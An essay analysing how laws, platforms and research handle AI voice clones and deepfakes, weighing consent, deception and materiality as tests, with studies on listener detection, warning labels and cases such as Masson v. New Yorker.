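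The European Commission lists inauthentic representations of people in documentaries among the uses of AI likely to mislead an audience. It accepts that a documentary may sometimes be evidently creative and so qualify for the lighter disclosure, but a documentary that also informs its audience needs the ordinary label.

The Commission's list of artistic works includes digital replicas of dead actors "or other persons" in films. A drama in which a replica of Bourdain played the lead for two hours could therefore use the lighter disclosure, while a new documentary with three cloned lines would probably need the ordinary label. That seems right, because viewers of the drama would know they were watching a performance, while viewers of the documentary would expect the voices to be real.

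A notice in the closing credits would come too late. If the notice came at the start of a long film, viewers may not remember an hour later which passages it covered. A caption under each cloned passage would be clearer, and so would Steve James's suggestion of letting the friend keep reading.

### Who may consent for the dead

The best person to ask for permission to recreate someone's speech after their death is that person, while they are alive. James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader, agreed before his death in 2024 that film-makers could recreate his performance with AI. Few people leave such instructions, and those who do can't foresee every script.

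After a person dies, their heirs usually own the copyright in their unpublished letters and emails, so a film-maker may need the heirs' permission to use the text. That permission doesn't automatically cover the person's voice, which someone else may control. The data protection duties that the European Commission describes for deepfakes apply only to living people, so relatives have to rely on national laws about voices and images. In the United States, rights over a dead person's voice and image vary from state to state.

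A 2024 California law lets whoever holds a dead celebrity's rights sue over unauthorised digital replicas in films and sound recordings. It exempts documentaries and biographical works, unless the maker intentionally creates the false impression that the replica is an authentic recording. Under a rule like that, a documentary could have a synthetic Bourdain read his email without anyone's permission if it disclosed that the voice was synthetic, but leaving that undisclosed would be much riskier.

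Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor and been told that "Tony would have been cool with that". His widow, Ottavia Busia-Bourdain, publicly denied having said so. This dispute shows why a family's agreement is weak evidence of what the dead person would have wanted. Relatives may disagree, an executor may handle contracts without knowing how the person felt, and an estate can earn money by agreeing.

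Permission from relatives is also limited, because they can allow someone to use a dead person's voice but can't turn their own words into that person's. Wales was very close to her brother, but the Arizona court still wouldn't accept her script as his words.

The need for permission probably fades with time, as the people a reenactment could hurt die too. In 2018 The Times of London commissioned a synthetic version of the speech that President John F. Kennedy was on his way to give in Dallas when he was assassinated in 1963. The text was already prepared, so the words were his in the way a politician's speeches usually are, and hardly any listener could have believed that he had lived to deliver them.

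## Does consent work as the test?

Suppose a living politician writes a speech and decides not to give it, but a newspaper releases it in a clone of his voice, labelled as a speech he never gave. He would probably still object, even though the words are his, because the newspaper made a decision that belonged to him. If he is right, speaking through someone's cloned voice without permission wrongs them even when nobody is fooled, and consent looks like the natural test for synthetic speech.

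### Whose decision it is

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. She judges a deepfake by whether the person in it would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Deception and malice are possible in any medium, but she finds deepfakes distinctive because they can use a person's own image or voice to portray them in ways they are unwilling to accept. Because people's faces and voices are closely linked to their identity, she thinks protection against such portrayals should be a fundamental moral right.

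Being unwilling isn't quite the same as not having consented. The mayor never approved the news outlet's Spanish version of her library statement, but she might be delighted with it. Someone else might sign a broad release and be horrified by the result. De Ruiter's test seems to get both cases right, but it requires guessing what the person would object to. A signature is easier to check, which may be why lawmakers prefer it.

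Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that theories based on harm are incomplete. On his "Authority Interest View", a deepfake is wrong when it subverts a person's legitimate interest in having authority over the uses of their image. A flattering clone that harmed nobody could therefore still wrong the person. Kirkpatrick lists de Ruiter among the writers who focus on harm, which seems a little unfair, since people can be unwilling to appear in something that does them no damage. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* reads her as objecting to unauthorised representation itself. Her test still differs from Kirkpatrick's because it depends on what the mayor would mind, rather than on who had the authority to decide.

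The Star Trek paper also considers simulations that respond to people. A recording fixes what the mayor appears to say, but if her clone answered the phone at city hall, strangers could have conversations with "her" that she knew nothing about. Her permission to translate a statement shouldn't count as permission for those conversations.

It is hard to tell where a person's authority over their voice ends. Nobody needs the mayor's permission to quote her, criticise her or imitate her at a party, although all of these affect how people see her. Whether a clone is more like talking about her or signing her name seems to depend, for most speech, on what the audience knows. If listeners think the mayor is speaking, the clone commits her to the words much as a forged signature would, but if they know she isn't, it resembles an impression. The politician with the undelivered speech still has a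 complaint, but it's hard to say how much worse the labelled clone is than printing his text.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case in which synthetic media wrongs the person depicted even when the audience knows it is fake. Benn points out in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that traditional objections to pornography don't explain this wrong. Objections about the sexual abuse of the people depicted don't apply to deepfakes, and objections about harm to viewers or third parties leave out why the person depicted might object. Stone reports in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that Benn concludes that using anyone's likeness in such material requires their permission. This is a good argument for requiring consent even when nobody is deceived, but it concerns pornography, so it doesn't show that a labelled joke about a library needs permission too.

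### Laws that require permission

American courts protected voices against imitation before software could clone them. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Although the agency had permission to use the song, the Ninth Circuit held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) that Midler could sue, because California law forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court applied the same rule in 1992 to a Frito-Lay advertisement that imitated Tom Waits, and *Midler* remains a leading precedent.

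It wouldn't help the mayor much. She isn't a singer, and whoever made her confess to a bribe wasn't selling anything.

Tennessee went much further with its ELVIS Act, which has applied since 1 July 2024. The Act gives everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice, including any simulation that people can readily identify as theirs. It allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised voice and anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. The software rule probably would not cover a general-purpose voice generator. The Act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody as far as the US Constitution protects them. Film-makers may also portray people as themselves, unless they intentionally create the false impression that the recording is authentic.

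The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. Senators from both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, and it was still before Congress at the end of that year. It covers highly realistic, computer-generated replicas, so it would not apply to the singer who imitated Midler. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas once notified. A living adult could license a replica for at most ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The exceptions resemble Tennessee's, and documentaries would again lose their protection if they passed a replica off as authentic.

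In 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law so that everyone, not just artists, could object when others shared realistic digital imitations of their face or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The proposal exempts parody, satire and social criticism, unless the imitation amounts to seriously harmful misinformation. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. Spain has also proposed stronger consent rules for images and voices, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026).

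Performers have obtained more detailed terms through their unions. The 2023 Hollywood contract, which ran until June 2026, required producers to get an actor's consent for a digital replica, whether they made it with the actor's help or from existing recordings. Producers also had to describe the intended use reasonably specifically. The contract exempted satire, commentary and biographical works, as well as changes that kept a performance substantially as scripted. The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. These terms bind only employers who have signed the contracts, so they don't protect people outside the industry, such as a mayor.

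A lawsuit by two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, shows why the description of the use matters. They sued the voice-cloning company Lovo in 2024, alleging that buyers on a freelance site had told them their recordings were for research and test scripts, and that Lovo had then sold clones of their voices. If their account is right, they agreed to be recorded but not to have their voices cloned and sold. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but allowed their claims under state privacy and consumer protection laws to proceed.

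None of these laws uses consent as its only test. They exempt satire and news, and under the American ones a documentary loses its exemption if it is deceptive.

### The health campaigner

A consent rule could most help private people whose voices have no market value. The campaigner case that the Oversight Board decided on 17 September 2026 involved an altered news interview with a young volunteer who works to improve health education for women and girls from ethnic minorities. In the altered video, she announces that she has a new official health role for her country and promises to show viewers how to stay in shape. She then exercises and gives diet advice while eating junk food. The real interview didn't cover diet or exercise. Kitson reports that the video was part of a series mocking her, some of which drew tens of millions of views.

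Meta's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't cover invented conduct, although its wording suggests a consent test. The rule therefore didn't apply to the video, even though the woman depicted could hardly have wanted it. Her case depended on the rest of the bullying policy, and Meta left the video up after finding no statement in it about her physical inferiority.

The Board overruled Meta and treated the video as bullying. Unless Meta widens the imagery rule, as the Board also asked, her protection will depend on whether a video ridicules her. A respectful fake in which she gave sensible advice about exercise would also have used her voice without her consent, but a ban on bullying would have been hard to apply to it.

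### "Non-consensual by default"

The Oversight Board had been much stricter about consent in June 2026, in its decision on the sexualised video. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it. One told the Board that the video was AI-generated and imitated a friend, who had already closed her account. No human at Meta reviewed the reports before the Board took the case, and Meta then only restricted the video to adults.

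Meta removes non-commercial intimate imagery from a private setting if the person is nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose and there are signs that they didn't consent. Those signs include a vengeful caption, information from the police or the media, or a report from the person shown. The woman in the video hadn't reported it, so Meta said it had no indication that she was a real person. The Oversight Board rejected this and found that "AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default", and Meta had to remove the video.

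That sentence could cover a cloned voice reading the weather, but the Board's recommendation to Meta covers only sexualised impersonation of real people. The presumption that WITNESS's *Consent at the Centre* recommends has the same limit. WITNESS would apply it even when the maker used pictures that the person had shared herself. That seems right for voices too, because a councillor who speaks at a public meeting hasn't agreed to supply a voice sample for cloning.

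The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues for a much wider rule. The institute, whose members have run content moderation at large platforms, treats the use of a likeness without permission as a harm whether or not the result is sexual. If a report alleged that a post depicted a real person without consent, the platform would presume the report was right unless the poster produced an opt-in record, a consent agreement or proof of being the person depicted. The institute would protect public figures as well, and it maintains that artistic expression would remain "fully preserved" because creators could still depict fictional people. That is hard to accept, because some satire depends on depicting a real person. Hustler's mock interview, for example, was a joke about Jerry Falwell and would not have worked with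 a fictional preacher.

I don't think the presumption carries over to most ordinary speech. The woman in a sexual deepfake has seldom agreed to it, and little of public value is lost when a platform removes it. The Board also pointed out that a label wouldn't be enough, because sharing and viewing the images causes harm even when nobody is misled. Ordinary synthetic speech differs on each point. Online creators routinely approve dubs of their own videos, journalists and satirists have good reasons not to ask for consent, and a spoken notice often prevents most of the harm. The Board accepted that platforms applying its presumption would sometimes remove consensual images, because the harm from sexual deepfakes is so severe. Few people would accept the same risk of wrongful removal to prevent a lesser harm, such as an unauthorised Spanish dub of a cookery teacher's video.

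A weaker test could work for private people. If the campaigner complains about a realistic fake of herself, the platform could take her word that she didn't agree and ask the poster to show permission or a good reason for not needing it. She shouldn't have to prove that the video is bullying or that it fooled anyone. Meta's manipulated imagery rule already requires a report from the person depicted, so Meta would mainly have to apply that rule to invented words and conduct.

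Relying on the victim's own report fails if she has left the platform, as the woman in the Instagram case had. Meta doesn't generally accept reports from friends as evidence, because it can't reliably verify that the friends are authorised, and false claims could lead it to remove material that consenting adults had shared. The Board would let users name trusted friends or relatives in advance who can report intimate imagery for them. That addresses Meta's objection fairly well and could extend to fake speech, but it only helps people who expected trouble.

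Giving a mayor the same power would be a mistake, because she could have the geese joke taken down by saying truthfully that she hadn't agreed to it.

### Permission can mislead, and its absence can be harmless

Synthetic speech can deceive an audience even when the speaker consents, as Eric Adams's calls did, and Brazil bans campaign deepfakes even when they are authorised. In advertising, a singer could license her voice clone to say that a face cream changed her life when she has never used it. This would satisfy a rule based on *Midler*, since the company asked and paid. American advertising rules, which protect buyers, would still prohibit the endorsement because it isn't her honest opinion, and her consent doesn't waive the buyers' protection.

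The person consenting may also have little real choice. An employee might agree to have his voice cloned for training videos because refusing his boss looks risky. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* treats consent as a key safeguard for digital copies of people but asks how anyone can meaningfully obtain, maintain or withdraw it. The actors' unions partly addressed this by bargaining collectively over terms that a single actor might have had to accept.

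Requiring consent would also forbid too much. Five of the six test clips lack the mayor's permission, so the test would reject the joke about geese and the accurate Spanish translation along with the invented bribe. A rule that applied only to cloned voices would miss the "not" edit, because the voice in it is real. A rule about stated uses would catch it, because the mayor agreed to publish a recording that said the library would stay open.

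The exceptions in voice laws protect the joke and perhaps the translation, but on grounds other than consent. A judge deciding whether a clip is parody or news has to consider its purpose and how the audience will understand it. The lack of permission doesn't help decide these cases, because it has already been established by the time the judge considers an exception.

Consent works better as a requirement for people who claim to speak for someone. The mayor's own office, an advertiser and a company selling copies of her voice all either present the words as hers or make money from her identity, and they can easily ask her permission. A comedian or a reporter uses her voice for a different purpose and may need to do so against her wishes.

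### How companies check for permission

A company that sells voice clones is well placed to ask for permission because it deals with the customer before any clip exists. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with the products from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. These four companies only had customers tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

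The other two did more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got round this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript had the speaker record a specific consent statement. A thief couldn't easily find a recording of the mayor saying those exact words, but he could generate one by cloning her voice with another company's product. Four of the six companies also asked only for a name or an email address to open an account, so a customer who lied might have been difficult to trace.

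ElevenLabs' live consent check goes further than a tick box, and OpenAI's consent statement resembles Descript's. A random sentence that the speaker must read aloud within a few seconds would be harder to fake than a fixed one, because a thief couldn't prepare the audio beforehand. Fast cloning software makes even that less secure.

These checks also come too early to show whether the person agreed to a particular clip. The mayor might pass a live check in January so that her office can translate her announcements. In June, an employee with the password could make the clone announce that the library is closing. The company would have a valid record that she consented to the clone, but no evidence that she agreed to that announcement. Asking the mayor to approve each script would fix this for a weekly announcement, but it would be tiresome for a company producing hundreds of lines a day, and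 it wouldn't work for a clone that makes up its answers during a phone call.

The Integrity Institute wants consent to be "affirmative, specific, and revocable", and gives OpenAI's video generator Sora as an imperfect model. Sora's "cameo" feature required people to record themselves before anyone could use their likeness, and let them choose who had access and withdraw it later. Revocability is the hardest of these conditions to meet for speech. A company can delete a mayor's voice clone within minutes of her asking, but it can't recall the audio files her staff have already downloaded and sent to the local radio station.

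## Does deception work as the test?

Eric Adams approved the phone calls in his cloned voice, but they still left some New Yorkers thinking he spoke Mandarin. A rule based on what listeners come to believe would address that problem. It would also allow the joke about geese, which a strict consent rule would forbid. But lawmakers can mean three things by deception: the maker intended to deceive, the clip is likely to deceive, or somebody came to believe something false.

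### Intent, likelihood and actual belief

Intent to deceive, likelihood of deceiving, and actual deception often don't occur together. A Spanish dub of a mayor's speech can deceive people although nobody meant it to, if a transcription error turns "not" into "now". A forger may fake a bribe confession so clumsily that nobody believes it. A literal-minded listener can believe a joke that was unlikely to fool anyone.

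| Version of deception | Rules that use it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The maker intended to deceive | Texas's and Michigan's election laws; X's 2020 policy, in part | Messages, drafts, payments, captions, a deliberately removed label |
| The clip is likely to deceive | Ofcom's Broadcasting Code; the EU's labelling duty; Meta's High Risk labels; YouTube's 2024 disclosure rule; India's ban on misleading campaign fakes; South Korea's ban; Michigan's law, in addition to intent | The clip, its setting, and who would probably hear it |
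| Somebody believed it | None of these; American fraud law usually requires it | Testimony, surveys, or records of what people did next |

The most common version of the test is whether a clip is likely to deceive, probably because an official can judge that from the clip and its setting, sometimes before anyone has heard it. Intent is harder to establish, since a maker like Steve Kramer can say he meant his fake as a warning. Actual belief is even harder to prove. In Kramer's case, prosecutors would have needed a Democrat who believed the fake Biden call and stayed home because of it.

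Australia's rule on synthetic radio hosts and the Brazilian decision against Evandro Leitão avoid the question altogether.

Officials who apply a likelihood test have mostly had to guess how listeners will react. Several recent experiments make the guess less rough.

### How often listeners miss a clone

In the usual experiment, people hear a clip and say whether the voice is real or AI-generated. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with ElevenLabs' instant voice-cloning product and played both clones and real recordings to 300 listeners. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025) used the same product with 50 listeners per experiment, after removing breaths and background noise from both kinds of clip. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (*Human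 detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 2026) gave Lavan's clips to 172 adults aged 18 to 30, who could play each clip only once. The largest study, by Müller and Choong (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026), was an online game with 1,768 players and speech from 138 old and new systems.

| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices taken for real | Real voices taken for synthetic |
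|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 28% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 44% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 29% | 36% |

The 29% figure is low partly because the game included older systems. Players missed 39% of the fakes from commercial services, almost exactly the share Barrington and colleagues found.

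Listeners may do somewhat better with politicians' voices. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of research on voices and identity, cites an experiment with political speeches in which people correctly identified about 72% of the synthetic ones. But in the study by Ivory and colleagues, people's confidence in a judgement about a voice was not a useful guide to whether it was right.

Sounding real is different from sounding like a particular person. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, a separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The rate was lower in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), where 1,290 listeners matched clones of 100 public figures to the genuine speaker in 59% of judgements. However, the same listeners matched two genuine recordings of one person only 69% of the time, and in most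 of these judgements they couldn't name the speaker. So a resident's claim that a clip "doesn't sound like" the mayor is weak evidence that it is fake, at least if he doesn't know her voice well.

People probably miss more clones in daily life than in experiments, where they are told to expect fakes. But someone who hears the mayor confess on the radio can also consider whether the confession is plausible and who is broadcasting it. The experiments exclude such clues by using neutral sentences, such as Lavan's about rainbows.

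The error rates matter for how lawmakers write a likelihood test. Barrington's and Lavan's teams used the same company's quick cloning product, yet a minority of listeners took the clones for real in one study and a majority did in the other. If a rule depends on whether a typical listener would be fooled, courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same voice. The EU's test avoids this problem because fooling part of the foreseeable audience is enough. On any of these figures, a good clone would fool enough people to meet that test unless the context reveals that it is synthetic.

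### A confession with a warning on it

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested something very close to the fabricated confession. Their 60-second video showed an invented local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. They made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A comparison group watched a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

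In an experiment with 275 Americans, 86.5% of those who saw the fake without a warning thought Carter was guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who had read the warning and 10.4% of the slot-machine group. The warning removed about half of the fake's effect. On average, warned viewers still rated Carter's guilt 0.60 standard deviations higher than the slot-machine group. In an earlier experiment with 175 people, the gap was 0.96, which psychologists would call large.

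Distrust of the warning doesn't explain this. In the earlier experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. A third experiment, with 223 British participants, replaced Carter with an AI-generated vegan influencer who admits that someone saw her eating meat. The warning reduced the share who believed this because of the video from 87.5% to 56.0%.

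The main reason for caution is that Carter is fictional, so participants who called him guilty may have meant guilty in the story, as film audiences blame a character for his crimes. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Real voters would also know other things about their mayor.

A larger follow-up used a fake witness instead of a fake confession. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In a deepfake podcast clip, a woman says she saw a politician drive away from a hit-and-run accident. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, accounting for about 13% of the variation in one experiment and 6% in the other, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen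 no video. Some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. This information and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with unwarned viewers who heard that she was a respected doctor.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike an unexplained event and will explain it with whatever they have, even a discredited accusation. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies the missing fact. The mayor can answer the "not" edit by playing her full recording, but she has no comparable evidence against an invented bribe.

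### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

The warnings in those experiments were blunter than most real labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. In both experiments, a label that mentioned only AI barely changed people's stated willingness to share the post.

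Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed twelve Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. Labels reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading" lowered people's belief that the events in the fake images had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

The effects are small, and both studies used images, so a spoken notice might work better or worse. Still, the results suggest that labels work best when they give people a reason to doubt the content as well as information about how it was made.

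Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points, and naming an AI model as the author made no significant difference, even though 92% of those who saw an authorship label believed it. That may be reasonable, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, whereas a confession is evidence only if it was made by the person it is attributed to.

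### What labels do to other content

When a platform labels some fakes, people may put more trust in whatever it leaves unlabelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by showing some participants six AI-generated images and labelling only three. These participants found the unlabelled images slightly more authentic than participants who saw no labels did. The effect was roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. That is small for one image, but it would benefit a forger whose clip escapes labelling.

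Labels can also make people doubt accurate content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels made people more sceptical of true claims shown with AI-generated images and more willing to accept false claims shown with human-made ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a human, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole article. A Spanish speaker who sees a label that just says "AI" on the approved translation might similarly doubt its correct statement that the library will stay open.

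General warnings seem to be worse. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people a notice that only said deepfakes exist, then a genuine video of the actor playing Carter. The notice didn't make them more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to 3. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such notices.

### Labelled and still harmful

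A clear spoken disclaimer on the fabricated confession meets the EU's labelling duty, but the Carter experiments suggest that many listeners will still believe the mayor took the money. Warned viewers also rated Carter much less suitable for public office than the comparison group did, by about one standard deviation. An opponent's political consultant could therefore label the clip honestly and still get most of what he wanted.

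Labels work better when the content is true. Someone who ignores the label on the Spanish translation and believes the message still believes something accurate, so the label only has to correct her impression of the voice and the occasion. A label on the confession has to undo a belief about the mayor's conduct, and the experiments suggest that labels do this badly.

Defenders of labels can reply that cutting the effect in half is still a large reduction, and that labels restrict speech far less than removal does. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that labels can give people information they lack while leaving them to decide what to watch. People who hear that a confession is fake and still distrust the mayor have made up their own minds, perhaps badly. If poor conclusions were reason enough to remove speech, a government could remove a great deal of it.

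This is a good reply for listeners, and it justifies preferring labels for parody, translation and most political argument. It is weaker for the mayor, who bears the harm and doesn't get to make the choice. Lawmakers can protect both by requiring the label and still letting her sue over what the clip says about her. The EU's rules work that way. Michigan's election law instead makes a deceptive clip lawful if it carries the right disclaimer, which seems too lenient given the Carter experiments.

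### Recordings as evidence

The philosopher Regina Rini worries more about how fakes affect trust in recordings generally than about particular fakes. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop". People learn most of what they know about public life from what others tell them, and recordings help keep those people honest. They can settle a dispute afterwards, and speakers are more careful when they know a recording may exist. If the mayor later denied having promised to keep the library open, somebody could play the tape, but that would settle the dispute only as long as people found it implausible that the tape was fake.

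The best evidence for such a loss comes from Müller and Choong, who repeated a listening game from 2021. Players in 2026 spotted fakes about as well as before, with 71.2% correct, down from 72.9% in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech.

The change may not be so general. The players chose to take part in a game about spotting deepfakes, and the newer game included more convincing fakes. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called the same human recordings human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the other clips were clones. Some of the drop that Müller and Choong measured could therefore be a reaction to the other clips in the game. Lavan's and Ivory's listeners also still tended to call a clone or a real voice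 human when they were unsure.

People who said or did something embarrassing can benefit from doubt about recordings by calling a genuine one fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Clark and Lewandowsky tested a version of it by putting their deepfake warning on genuine videos. The share of viewers who thought Carter guilty because of his real confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. For the influencer, the share fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the difference in average guilt ratings could easily have been chance. Most viewers still believed both confessions. The warning also seemed to come from the platform, and people would presumably give less weight to a denial from the politician himself.

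Outside the laboratory, people also doubt genuine speech, as viewers did with Zohran Mamdani's Mandarin video. Courts face a more technical version of the problem. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* warns that the automatic systems forensic laboratories use to identify speakers are much less reliable on cloned voices. An examiner therefore needs to establish whether a recording is original before comparing it with a suspect's voice.

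A deception test applied to one clip at a time can't do much about effects that build up across many clips. Thousands of clearly labelled, harmless clones could make people more doubtful of recordings, even if none of the clones deceived anyone.

### When nobody believes it

Suppose the mayor's press officer annoys his colleagues, so they clone his voice to make a clip of him sobbing and begging to keep his job. They pass it around the office as a joke. Everyone knows he never said it, so the clip isn't meant or likely to deceive anyone, and it doesn't. It still humiliates him, and labeling the clip as synthetic would only repeat what his colleagues already know.

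The viewers who knew that Carter's confession was fake but thought him guilty anyway fall between that case and ordinary deception. They weren't mistaken about whether the recording was genuine, but they drew a conclusion about him that it couldn't support. A rule about deception therefore has to specify whether it concerns the belief that the person spoke the words or the belief that what the words say about them is true. Most rules on synthetic speech focus on whether people will think the recording is real, and leave damage to reputation to defamation law.

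Neither kind of rule helps the press officer much, because nobody believes anything false about him. He objects to his colleagues using his voice to ridicule him. His complaint is closer to Adrienne de Ruiter's objection to portraying people in ways they are unwilling to accept, and an employer could treat the ridicule as bullying without showing that anyone was fooled.

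## Does materiality work as the test?

Strictly speaking, cutting a cough out of the mayor's library statement deceives listeners into thinking she didn't cough, but hardly anyone wants a rule against that. Lawmakers and platforms therefore limit their rules to changes or false beliefs that matter, usually with the word "material" or "substantial". But they use these words for three different things: the size of an edit, its effect on what the audience thinks or does, and the importance of the subject to the public.

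### Size, effect and public importance

The EU AI Act's marking duty exempts systems that don't "substantially alter" their input. The European Commission judges this mostly by the effect of a change, though the wording seems to refer to its size. The Commission considers changes to the content's "meaning, style or intent" as well as its format and type. India's exemption for translation is similarly ambiguous, since altering a "material part" of a speech could mean altering a large part or an important one.

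Under Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017), whether a factual programme is materially misleading depends on its context, its editorial approach, the nature of the misleading material and, "above all", the harm or offence that results or could result. Ofcom won't consider a complaint under this rule if it is only about inaccuracy, though news has its own accuracy rules. A local historian would have no case if a documentary gave the wrong year for the library's opening, but residents might if it wrongly said the library had closed. The Gaza documentary failed this test because the missing fact affected how far viewers should trust the narrator.

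Meta's High Risk label requires both a potential to deceive and public importance. Its *Misinformation* policy lists cropping, shortening and adding music as edits that are often harmless. But in the Duterte case, the Oversight Board wanted a label on a video with an added song and chants, because it could deceive people during a significant public event.

American election laws vary more. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* found that state lawmakers used five main terms for the media they wanted to control, including "materially deceptive media". Under California's 2019 law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a recording qualifies only if it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and give that person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the original would have given. Both conditions concern the recording's effect on its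 audience. The law also limits in advance which subjects count as important, because it protects only candidates and applies only in the 60 days before an election. It expires on 1 January 2027 unless lawmakers extend it.

In Michigan's law the word "materially" adds little, and the separate requirement of likely harm does most of the work.

### Janet Malcolm's quotations

Courts had to decide which altered words matter long before anyone could clone a voice. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. Its board dismissed him soon after he presented his own theories about Freud in a 1981 lecture. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length for a December 1983 New Yorker article, which was followed by a book. One reviewer thought Masson's own words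 revealed him as a "grandiose egotist".

Masson sued for libel, arguing that many of those words weren't his. Malcolm had more than 40 hours of tape, and the Court compared six printed passages with the recordings.

| What Malcolm printed | What the tapes contain | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior colleagues treated him "like an intellectual gigolo" | They liked him in private but thought him too junior to be seen with | Yes, because the phrase suggests trading integrity for gain |
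| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He called its library "priceless", and elsewhere spoke of "great parties" there | Yes, though this was a closer question |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" the name, which his family had once used | No |
| He had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture, and "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because he believed it | Yes |
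| Analysts would call him the greatest "who ever lived", after Freud | He held a position that no other analyst held | Yes, because nothing on tape was so arrogant |
| Told that silence was the honourable course, he refused: "he had the wrong man" | He had also heard that silence would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

Malcolm denied inventing anything and said she had taken notes during conversations she didn't record. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the Court had to assume Masson's account was right.

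As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or was reckless about whether they were, the same standard under which Jerry Falwell lost. He argued that if Malcolm had deliberately changed his words beyond correcting grammar and syntax, she knew the quotations were false. The Court rejected this argument, holding that a deliberate change is not a knowing falsehood "unless the alteration results in a material change in the meaning".

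Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, gave several reasons for not treating every alteration as false. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a tape add punctuation and trim rambling answers. He saw no way to separate tidying from other changes without considering what a reasonable reader would understand. Libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, and a change that preserves the meaning doesn't cause that damage.

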